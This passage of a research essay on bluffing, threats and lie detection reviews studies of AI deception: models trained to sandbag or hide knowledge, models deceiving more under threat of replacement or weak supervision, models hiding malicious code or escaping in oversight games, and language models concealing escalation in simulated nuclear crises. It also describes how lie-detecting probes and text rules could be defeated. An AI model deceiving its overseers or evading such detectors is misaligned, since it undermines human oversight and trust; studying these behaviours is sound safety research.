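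Heller and Mohlin prove that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, such a population can be stable only if everybody plays efficiently, in the way that gives the largest total payoff. Everybody in a stable population also stays at the lowest level of sophistication, since deception gains them nothing. Let *g* be the most an agent can gain by departing from efficient play while its partner sticks to it. Let *k*<sub>n</sub> be the resources level *n* requires and *q*<sub>n</sub> the chance that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level. The effective cost of deception is the smallest value of *k*<sub>n</sub>/*q*<sub>n</sub>. If the game includes a way to punish cheats, efficient play is stable if and only if *g* is no greater than the effective cost of deception.

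For example, suppose an agent gains 4 by cheating a cooperative partner, but loses 3 to the sophistication needed to deceive. If deception works half the time, a deceiver gains 2 on average, which is less than the 3 it loses, so cooperation survives. If deception works 90% of the time, a deceiver gains 3.6 on average, which is more than it loses, so deceivers spread. Cooperation is then no longer stable, and no other stable pattern replaces it.

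In this model, a cognitive arms race happens only while the population is away from a stable state, or in special games such as rock-paper-scissors, where several levels of sophistication can coexist. The cleverer players win more often, but the effort of being clever cancels out all their extra winnings.

The model can't settle whether liars or detectors gain more from capability, because it treats lying and detecting lies as one ability. Heller and Mohlin defend this as a reasonable approximation, since both depend on understanding other minds. They add that their results would still hold if less sophisticated agents occasionally fooled more sophisticated ones. But the argument from transparency depends on showing that equally capable agents can't deceive each other, which the model assumes. The model does show that agents can benefit from deception even if equals always detect each other's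 lies, provided that an agent can become more capable than the rest without giving up too much.

### How well people catch liars

In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of many experiments in which people judged, without special aids, whether someone was lying. The judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what others tell them. Since people have had as long to learn to lie as to catch lies, this is some evidence about what happens when liars and judges are equally capable. But the judges in such experiments usually know little about the speaker and can't check what they hear, so the experiments leave out most of what should help someone catch a lie.

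People are little better at catching lies from AI. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which a player questions two language models about an incident such as a leaked password. One of the models has permission to lie, and the player has to decide which. In 415 completed sessions, players picked the liar 56.6% of the time. A simple rule based on the text of the answers picked it 75.6% of the time by using evidence that most players didn't use. The lying model's answers were shorter, more hedged and less helpful. A liar that knew the rule could defeat it by writing longer and more helpful answers.

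### Reading a model from the inside

When the liar is an AI system, a lie detector may be able to examine its internals. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 language models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it had already answered correctly, adding instructions that led it to be honest or to lie. Some were direct instructions to lie, while others put the model under pressure or gave it a role to play.

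One detector was another language model, which read the first model's written reasoning and answer and judged whether it was lying. Two were probes, small programs trained to recognize lies from the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. The first probe used the numbers from the answer. The second used the numbers from a later point, when the researchers had asked the model whether it had just lied and it replied yes or no. The fourth detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and examined how likely the model was to give each reply.

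All four detectors did better on more capable models, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between a detector's accuracy and the model's rank on an index of general capability. Cooney and colleagues take this as some evidence that a model's internal record of whether it is being honest becomes easier to read as models improve. That favors detection, but only for a detector with full access to the model. The researchers trained three of the detectors separately on each model, which the target of a threat could not do with a rival that kept its workings secret.

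They then trained 13 models to hide something. One type assumed the user was a woman and used feminine word endings when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. Another did badly on purpose on mathematics questions in English. Except for the judge, the detectors did much worse on these models. Each figure below is the average of the share of lies a detector caught and the share of honest statements it cleared.

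| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe reading the answer** | 85% | 52% |
| **Probe reading the reply to "did you lie?"** | 81% | 65% |
| **Unrelated questions** | 85% | 50% |

The judge model still scored 82%, but partly because the researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning, which the judge could read, clearly showed what the model was hiding. They also never told the models to keep their lies out of that reasoning.

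Part of the drop came from where the researchers set the cut-off for calling something a lie. Given one lie and one honest answer, each probe still gave the lie a higher suspicion score about 75% of the time. Training seems to have caused the rest of the second probe's decline, since that probe scored 85% when a model kept the secret about gender because it was instructed to. The first probe and the unrelated questions did badly on that secret even when the model was following an instruction, so they may have learned to recognize one style of lying. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors like these can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may help as one check among several.

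*Telling FIBS* (2026), a later study, is more encouraging. It found that probes can detect sabotage and catch deception that a model doesn't put into words, which a judge reading its reasoning would miss. One of its data sets, taken from games of Among Us, separates lying from merely being on the deceptive side. Honest players in these games rarely lie, so the researchers instructed models in honest roles to say something false. Without these examples, a probe could score well by recognizing which side a player was on.

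All of these methods need access to a model's reasoning, its internal numbers or the probabilities behind its replies. A company can examine its own model, but a threatener can refuse inspection, and even one that means to carry out its threat may refuse in order to protect other secrets. A bluffer that expected inspection could also train itself against known probes. Cooney and colleagues did not test models that had done this.

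### Judging by words and conduct

An agent that can't look inside its rival can still judge it by its words and past behavior. Researchers study this with party games such as Mafia, also called Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile group. The rest try to identify them through discussion, then vote on whom to expel. Early results suggested that capability helped the liars. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar game called Hoodwinked, in which killers played by GPT-4 escaped more often than killers played by smaller models. But a strong liar fooling weaker players doesn't show what happens when the other players improve too.

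Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared lying with catching lies in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had many models play against one another, then used the Elo system from chess to give each model one score as a deceiver and another as a guard. A player with a 400-point lead wins ten games out of eleven. In the game Mafia, both scores rose with a model's general ability, but the guard score rose faster.

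An invented example shows why the difference in rates matters. Suppose guards and deceivers start with equal scores, and each extra point of general ability adds 1.5 points to a guard's score and 1 point to a deceiver's. After both gain 400 points of general ability, the guard wins 76% of the time, which is above the two-thirds line. If the rates are reversed, the guard wins 24% of the time.

Whether lying or catching lies gained more from capability depended on the game. Stronger models were better at judging a debate between two others, but no better at persuading the judge of a false answer. In a simulated escape from a laboratory, guards improved with capability while escapees did not. But models that hid malicious code gained more than those that inspected it. Stronger models wrote working code more often, though the code that worked was no better hidden.

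Guards did much worse against stronger opponents. Engels and colleagues estimated that overseeing a model 400 points more capable would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% of the time in Debate. The oversight was done in steps, with each model checking a slightly stronger one, which then became the next guard. If winning the game is like seeing through a bluff, a 13.5% chance of being caught would not deter even a bluffer that stood to lose 40.

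#### General ability is only part of it

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia to a single exchange. A detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies it, and one remaining villager has to decide which of them to believe. They found that a simple formula predicts the mafioso's chance *p* of winning:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*).

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at telling what it knows, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If *m* is greater than *d* by 1, the mafioso wins 50% of the time when *v* is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Costa and Vicente call *v* "detection", but a higher *v* helps the villager only when the detective is more convincing than the mafioso. When the mafioso is more convincing, a higher *v* makes the villager easier to fool. The result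 therefore depends heavily on whether honest agents can make themselves believed.

When the formula was fitted to 14,000 games between ten models, larger models did not have a consistent advantage. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, was the best villager and chose correctly 85.7% of the time, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%. As the detective, one model revealed what it knew in the first round of nearly every game, while another did not reveal it at all in 70% of games.

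Training can also matter more than size. Saad and colleagues trained a small model to find the two traitors among five players in Avalon, a game in which traitors can secretly sabotage the players' missions. The model's only input was what the players said and a public record of votes and missions. On 25 games it had not seen, it outperformed three much larger general models and matched Claude Opus 5.5, which was among the strongest available. It had an advantage that a real target of deception might lack, because language models generated the conversations from a fixed list of tactics and the liars never learned how the detector worked.

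#### Does more evidence help?

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, gave a language model transcripts of Mafia games and asked it to name the two mafia players. It named at least one of them 52% of the time when the players were GPT-4o models and 59% of the time when they were people, which suggests that the GPT-4o players hid better. But the difference in message length may have affected the results, because the GPT-4o players wrote over 100 words per message and the people wrote about six.

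The results fit the idea that lies become harder to maintain as evidence builds up. In the games between models, the detector's success rate rose from 31% after the first day to 69% after the third. Some of that increase is automatic, because anyone the mafia kills at night must be innocent. But by the third day, guessing among the eight players who had not died at night would be right only 46% of the time, well below the detector's 69%.

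*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic about detection. In its 100 games of Werewolf, players were right only 52% of the time about whether others were being deceptive, and the werewolves won 70 games to the villagers' 10. But the rules favor werewolves. If players in a game of this size expelled someone at random each day, and nobody could protect the victims at night, the werewolves would win about 77% of the time. The 52% figure is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives the number of statements it analyzed as both 7,320 and 324, and counts a statement as deceptive only if the speaker privately admitted that it was.

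Repeated contact gives detectors a longer record to check, but it also gives liars time to build trust. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), models repeatedly played Avalon, a game with hidden traitors, and remembered earlier games. The two players with the best reputations joined about 46% more missions than the two with the worst. When models had more time to think, the traitors let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games (75%), compared with 36% of a larger set of games in which models thought only briefly. Some players warned that relying on past games could be a trap.

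Twelve games are too few to show how much thinking time matters. The players' memories were unusually good evidence because each game ended by revealing everyone's role. In real disputes, a successful bluff may never come to light, so an agent's record may include only the bluffs that failed.

### When others doubt the truth

A detector also has to believe honest agents, and experiments on language models show that this can be difficult. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four models choose among four rooms. Three held food, which was worth more to a model that didn't have to share it, and the fourth was deadly. One model knew which room was deadly, but the others didn't know that anyone knew.

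Honest warnings did little good. When the informed model named the deadly room, at least one of the others still entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of all other games. In games where the informed model was honest, 44% of the other models that openly doubted its warning entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. The doubters may have suspected a trick to keep them away from food.

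Casey and colleagues then told all the models that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which one. When the informed model was honest, the share of games in which somebody entered the deadly room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The listeners were no more capable than before, but they now had a reason to think a warning might be based on real knowledge. The change also made most of the informed models more honest, perhaps because the others pressed them to say what they knew, but some lied more directly. The number of games with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed model denied having the information.

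Like the model that gave an honest warning, a threatener that has truly committed itself may not be believed. Suspicion protects a target from bluffs but leads it to defy some real threats.

### Willing to lie, or good at it

Studies of how often models deceive measure their willingness to do it, which can differ greatly from their skill. In the first version of Four Bridges, the informed model deceived the others in 73% of games. Three of the eight models did so in every game, and one did in only 6%. Casey and colleagues counted silence as deception if it left others in danger, and many of the models they classed as deceptive had told no lies. In the two model families they compared, the more capable models were no more honest than the rest.

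Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, gave nine leading models pairs of tasks that differed only in whether something tempted or pressed the model to deceive, such as a reward, a threat of replacement or a gap in supervision. Every model deceived more often when tempted or pressed, and one model's deception rate on long tasks rose from 3% to nearly 100%. More capable models did not consistently deceive more or less than weaker ones. When tempted or pressed, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 deceived in 67% of cases when reporting the results of software tools, compared with 36% for the much larger Claude Opus 5. On coding tasks, Haiku deceived in 28% of cases and Opus in 64%.

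Developers can also change a model's willingness to deceive directly. Casey and colleagues used a method that shifts a model's internal activity towards honesty while the model runs. At the strongest setting, it reduced deception in one open model from 86% of games to none.

An AI system's willingness to lie helps predict whether it will bluff, but is of little use in predicting whether liars or detectors will do better. A model that lies constantly might be easy to catch, and one that rarely lies today might lie very well if its goals or incentives changed. An agent that cares only about its own goals will bluff whenever it expects to gain, which is already the assumption behind the line at *V*/(*V* + *L*).

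### Rivals far beyond present systems

Researchers can test a lie detector only on lies they have already identified by other means. Cooney and colleagues call this a kind of circularity, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The best-hidden lies never enter the tests, so measured accuracy may be too high. A capable model might also recognize a test and lie clumsily in it, saving its better methods for later.

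Trends among present models may not continue either. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a task to rise with general ability only within a certain range and then level off. If detection levelled off before deception did, the advantage guards now gain in Mafia would eventually shrink and could reverse. These games also contain no explicit threats, although researchers have tested models in simulated nuclear crises that include them.

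The experiments don't show which skill gains more from capability, but the limits of each skill offer some guidance. An agent that bluffed perfectly about its willingness to carry out a threat would say and do exactly what an agent that meant it would, so no detector, however capable, could tell the two apart by their words. The text rule in RogueAI worked because the liar wrote differently from the honest model, and a better liar might not. But an agent that lies about its strength still lacks the weapons it claims to have, however well it talks. Greater capability may therefore make it easier to catch an agent that exaggerates what it can do, but harder to catch one that exaggerates what it is willing to do, unless the target can inspect that agent's internal workings or has seen how it behaved when others refused its demands.

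## Whether secrecy and bluffing make more threats get carried out

A target that can't tell a bluff from a real threat sometimes resists a real one, which leads to harm. In the bluffing game with 20% of agents resolved, half of the others bluff, and targets resist two-thirds of the threats they receive. A resolved agent carries out its threat whenever its target resists, so 13.3% of all encounters (two-thirds of 20%) end in an executed threat. If targets could see which agents were resolved, they would yield to those agents and ignore the rest, and no agent would carry out a threat.

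Bluffers in this game cause harm only indirectly, by giving targets a reason to resist agents that will carry out their threats. A target loses an average of 6 per encounter, 2 in payment and 4 in harm. If it could tell which agents would carry out their threats, it would still pay the 2 but avoid the harm.

The number of executions depends on how many agents are resolved.

| Agents that are resolved | Encounters that end in an executed threat |
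|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 13.3% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 40% | none |

The number of threats carried out rises in step with the number of resolved agents until a third of agents are resolved. Beyond that, targets yield to everyone, and no threats are carried out. So while fewer than a third are resolved, more threats end in harm if a few more agents learn to bind themselves but can't prove that they have.

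Lie detectors reduce how often threats are carried out, even when they increase bluffing. With 20% of agents resolved, a detector that is right 65% of the time leads 93% of unresolved agents to bluff, but only 7.6% of encounters end with a threat carried out. Most real threats pass the test, so targets resist fewer of them. The share of encounters that end this way falls to 2.9% at 82% accuracy and 0.7% at 95%.

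These figures support the argument from transparency, but they assume that the number of resolved agents stays the same when targets can see more.

### When visible commitments encourage threats

An unresolved agent that secretly made itself resolved would be worse off, because targets would still resist two-thirds of the time. If targets can see the change, every unresolved agent has reason to make it, so every encounter begins with a real threat. If all targets are free to yield, no agent carries out its threat, but each target loses 10 per encounter instead of 6.

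Now suppose that some targets have already bound themselves never to yield, and that threateners can't see this in time. The table gives the share of encounters in which the threatener carries out the threat.

| Targets bound to refuse, unseen | If threateners' resolve is hidden | If it is visible and they can bind themselves |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.3% | none |
| 5% | 13.3% | 5% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 20% |
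| 40% | 13.3% | 40% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 10% |

When threateners' resolve is hidden, bound targets don't change how many threats are carried out in this range, because the other targets yield more often and overall resistance stays at two-thirds. When resolve is visible, every agent makes a real threat, and every bound target suffers the threatened harm. Transparency therefore leads to more threats being carried out than secrecy does once more than 13.3% of targets are bound. This reverses at about 41%, when unresolved agents no longer gain by binding themselves and only the original 20% make threats.

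Partial gains in credibility could therefore make conflict worse, as Clifton warns. The gain is partial here because threateners can show their commitments but targets can't. If threateners could also see which targets had committed to refusing, they would leave those targets alone.

Targets have a good reason to bind themselves not to yield when everyone is threatening them. A bound target loses nothing if threateners see its commitment in time, and 30 if they miss it. Binding itself is therefore better than paying 10 if threateners notice more than two-thirds of the time. Suppose they notice three-quarters of the time and 60% of targets bind themselves. A bound target then loses 7.5 on average, less than the 10 it would otherwise have paid. But threateners miss the commitments of 15% of all targets, so 15% of encounters end in an executed threat, slightly more than under secrecy. Threateners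 still gain on average, because only 27% of the targets that seem free to yield are actually bound.

### Commitments made before the other side's are known

Errors of this kind can happen even when no one conceals anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each can verify what the other has done only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

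Suppose two agents are dividing a resource worth 100, and each can either stay flexible or lock in a demand for 60. Two flexible agents would split the resource equally, and a flexible agent facing a locked one would accept 40. Two locked agents would fight and get 10 each. If each agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is still flexible, locking in is worth 50 on average and staying flexible is worth 48. Both therefore lock in and get 10. A moment later each can inspect the other perfectly, but by then neither can back down.

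An agent could instead commit to demanding 60 unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. The Center notes that others who see that the agent will back down can exploit this by demanding more. The agent may therefore prefer to make its demand unconditional. Clifton describes a similar choice about how wide a range of settlements to accept. Depending on what each agent expects from the other, both may do best to commit to narrow ranges, which may not overlap.

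Two agents can also clash in this way without having made commitments. Clifton imagines an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would fight even if each knew everything about the other. He thinks this extreme is unlikely but warns that training can favor milder forms of hostility. If developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can gain by lowering its own score if that lowers a rival's score more.

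### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied language models that could threaten one another and hide their plans. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The scenarios included a dispute that allies were watching, a race for minerals and a threat to a regime's survival.

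On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an action publicly and chose one privately from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcement and the choice didn't have to match.

| Model | Action matched signal | Went further than signalled | Did less than signalled | Wins in 12 games against other models |
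|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 4 |

Claude more often hid how far it was willing to go than bluffed by signalling more than it then did. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at higher levels it went further than it had signalled in 60% to 70% of cases. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records but failed to adapt to it.

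In one game, GPT-5.2's history of bluffing seems to have left its rival, Gemini, unprepared. GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 of the 20 turns, and once signalled a nuclear threat but kept fighting conventionally. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's words and actions did not match, and predicted an all-out conventional effort for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Its behavior also depended heavily on deadlines: it lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one.

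#### Threats that rarely worked

Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, with similar success rates of 27% and 29%. Payne argues that GPT-5.2's threats lost credibility because it so often failed to act on them. Claude followed through more reliably, but the similar success rates don't suggest that this made its opponents more likely to back down on the next turn.

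The 27% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. It also doesn't measure how often targets gave in. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing, so no threat aimed at winning a concession succeeded in these games. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

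The scoring may help explain this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Carrying out a threat was therefore often beneficial in itself, whereas in the bargaining models it makes the threatener worse off. A player that understood these incentives would use force often even if it knew exactly what its opponent was thinking.

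Payne's description is also inconsistent about when a model saw its rival's signals. In one passage, signals are a way to communicate within a turn, but in another they became visible only on the next turn, alongside the action. If the second is right, a false signal could not mislead a rival about the current turn and could only affect the signaller's reputation.

#### The erratic model and the accidents

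Gemini came closest to playing the madman, presenting unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Opponents rated its signals as not credible 21% of the time, more than twice the rate for either of the others. It was also the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, in a scenario whose instructions stated that whoever struck first would probably survive.

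Gemini won four of its 12 games, which fits McManus's finding that a reputation for madness weakens deterrence. But this is weak evidence, because a player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer about 19% of the time. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, whichever model played him, so some of Gemini's remarks about its reputation may have come from the role. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive style when playing either leader.

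The games also tested what happens when only one side knows that an escalation was unintended. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with something one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action was replaced was told about the accident. These accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks, where it had chosen a final warning in one case and a more limited campaign in the other.

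The prompts suggested that models consider telling their opponents about accidents, but no model did so explicitly. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and as evidence of an aggressive character. Some models tried to use this to their advantage. After one accident, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was.

Admitting the accident might not have helped, because a deliberate attacker could also have claimed that its attack was an accident. But if the opponent could have checked a trustworthy record of what the model had chosen, it would have known whether the attack was deliberate. The accidents are the clearest case for transparency in these games, although transparency would have prevented only the misreadings that followed them.

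#### Trusted rivals, and what 21 games can show

Payne also argues that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on turn 1, and their game ended on turn 9. Each pairing played only one game, so these results can't show how credibility affects conflict in general. They do show that being open about aggressive intentions won't keep the peace.

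Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all of the findings with statistical confidence. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from those without in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain all the changes. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found similar differences in style among an earlier generation of models, across nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which is some evidence that the differences weren't chance. Payne wrote that some follow-up work was already underway, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists his simulation as one setting where it may test how models bargain. A version in which the winner also lost something by escalating would better test whether secrecy leads agents to carry out threats.

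### Iraq before 2003

In March 2003 a coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq after threatening to use force unless Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq no longer had these programs. To the extent that the threat depended on that demand, the coalition invaded because it wrongly believed Iraq had not complied.

A popular explanation is that Saddam Hussein deliberately kept others unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, mainly to deter Iran. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the invasion, did much to spread this view with its 2004 report. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the group reached this conclusion and also found that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons. If this is right, the ambiguity Iraq used to deter Iran provoked the United States.

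Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, traces this account to a few sources. After his capture, Saddam told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had feared an Iranian invasion, and Piro concluded that this fear was why Saddam had left doubts about his weapons. An Iraqi general called the strategy "deterrence by doubt". The general later withdrew the claim and said that Western media reports had influenced him.

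Helfont reports that scholars have found no trace, in millions of pages of captured Iraqi files, of a strategy to make people think Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had told the world for a decade that it had none. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw." The lack of a written plan would prove little by itself, because Saddam made strategy personally and often kept his thoughts from his advisers. But if he wanted people to think he might have the weapons, it is hard to see why he repeatedly told his own officials that he didn't.

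*Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the Iraq Survey Group's report on Saddam's aims, concludes that he wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. It also concludes that his main goal from 1991 to 2003 was to get the sanctions lifted. He could have wanted weapons because of Iran without wanting Iran to think he already had them. The report relied heavily on interviews with prisoners, and it acknowledges that many of them feared prosecution and avoided sensitive subjects.

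#### Punished for each admission

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers a rival explanation. Iraq hid its programs at first and then had to decide how much to admit. Both new admissions and continued denial made it less likely that sanctions would be lifted. Saddam also had trouble controlling what his subordinates did and disclosed. In a talk at Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer described debates inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose and deny.

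*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on recordings of Saddam's meetings, develops this account. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil had advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. Saddam expected the inspections to end quickly. That August he complained to his advisers that he had received nothing, "not even a piece of bread", in return for giving up his weapons.

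The policy changed when Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995 and began telling inspectors what he knew. Officials gathered boxes of documents from the weapons programs, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later concluded that Iraq had genuinely tried to come clean and that major concealment had ended that year. But at the time, the new material included weapons work that the United Nations hadn't suspected, and it convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled deceiver. They took each admission as a sign that there was more to find.

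Iraq's leaders also came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever they did. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq largely stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, and that October Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam.

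Helfont describes another motive, proposed by the scholar Gregory Koblentz. Saddam had put the agency that protected him from coups in charge of hiding the weapons. To learn how the concealment had worked, inspectors needed access to that agency, but American intelligence, which wanted Saddam gone, had penetrated the inspections. Like the army with a weak point, Iraq could not prove its innocence without exposing itself to attack. *Sanctions with Inspectors* agrees that such demands became too great to accept after 1998, but puts more weight on the lack of assurance before then.

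Iraq is therefore a poor example of the ambiguity that Baliga and Sjöström modelled, though their reasoning may still apply to other countries. It better illustrates how a country can remain opaque after it no longer wants to hide. Iraq had destroyed its records, so it could no longer prove that it had complied, and its innocent actions looked suspicious. American intelligence intercepted an order to clean a site before inspectors arrived and took it as evidence of a cover-up, when the Iraqis were worried about residue from a program they had ended long before.

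Proof might not have prevented the invasion. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. If that is right, convincing evidence that Iraq had no nuclear program would have removed the main reason for war. But if American leaders were determined to remove Saddam anyway, better evidence would have changed only how they justified the war.

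### Reducing the harm when bargaining fails

If secrecy, error and badly timed commitments sometimes lead agents to carry out threats, the agents could try to make those threats less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on safe Pareto improvements, an idea that Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes some agents better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents don't have to agree on what would be fair, and each can keep demanding as much as before.

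One version is a surrogate goal. The target builds a successor that also dislikes some harmless event, and dislikes it slightly more than the harm that people would otherwise threaten. Clifton's example is somebody running a simulation of clouds. A threatener can threaten to simulate clouds, and the successor will give in as readily as it would to a threat of real harm. If the successor refuses and the threatener simulates the clouds, the target's original interests don't suffer.

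In the bluffing game with 20% of agents resolved, surrogate goals would not reduce the number of executed threats. Agents would bluff and targets would resist as often as before, and 13.3% of encounters would still end with an executed threat. But none of those threats would do targets real harm, so their average loss would fall from 6 to 2. That is as good for targets as being able to see which agents were resolved, and it doesn't require threateners to reveal anything.

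The harmless event has to be almost as unwelcome to the threatener as carrying out the real threat. In the game, a bluffer backs down because it would lose 12 by inflicting the harm and only 5 by retreating. If it lost only 1 by simulating clouds, it would do that rather than retreat, and every bluffer would become resolved. A slight difference is enough to make the threatener prefer the harmless event, though a spiteful one would still want to inflict real harm. So might one that wanted to frighten other targets that had no surrogate goals.

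In another version, agents that fail to reach a deal accept the result of a simulated war, as the two countries do in Clifton's agenda. The Center mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent. Suppose the two AIs that each demanded 60 are equally strong and agree to accept the result of a simulated war. When their demands clash, each has an even chance of taking all 100, so each gets 50 on average instead of 10.

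But this also changes what each AI wants to demand. Locking in a demand for 60 gets it 60 from a flexible opponent and 50 from a locked one, while staying flexible gets it 50 and 40 respectively. Each therefore locks in its demand. This does no harm if both are willing to accept a simulated war. If one of them turns out not to be, they fight a real war they might otherwise have avoided.

The Center therefore looks for rules that stop these agreements from encouraging larger demands. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not joined the agreement. Foreknowledge independence is stricter in one respect, because the agent must demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone can meet the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have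 demanded only 50% had it known that its counterpart would refuse a simulated war. Researchers have not settled which condition agents would need to meet.

#### How much transparency these schemes need

A surrogate goal requires transparency mainly from the target. A threatener will switch to the harmless threat only if it can verify that the target will give in as readily as it would to a real one. Otherwise the target could pretend to adopt the surrogate goal and ignore every threat against it. The Center suggests that threateners might only need to verify that the target had changed its successor's goals and handed all its decisions over to that successor. If some doubt remained, the target could compensate threateners by choosing a harmless event that was slightly easier for them to bring about.

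Surrogate goals may work only if the target adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. Suppose the target first decides which threats its successor will resist, knowing that a surrogate goal will soon make those threats harmless. It then loses nothing by telling the successor to resist them all. A threatener that learned of this would go back to threatening real harm.

Simulated wars require more openness from both sides. The simulation needs accurate information about each side's strength, and each side must be sure that the other will accept defeat. A sealed box containing copies of both agents could run the simulation without revealing their secrets, but the agents would still have to check that the copies were genuine.

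The most general scheme comes from a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues. According to the Center, the paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. The two AIs that demanded 60 would each be guaranteed at least 40 instead of 10. But the agents must also be able to verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to programs that nobody submitted. Otherwise, an agent might worry that others had raised their demands because it was willing to accept a softer outcome. The result depends on assumptions about how agents expect non-participants to behave, and the Center is still examining whether these assumptions hold.

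Agents could also rule out these schemes by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but it isn't certain enough to rely on this. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, and it plans to test whether they recommend irreversible commitments that would prevent such agreements later.
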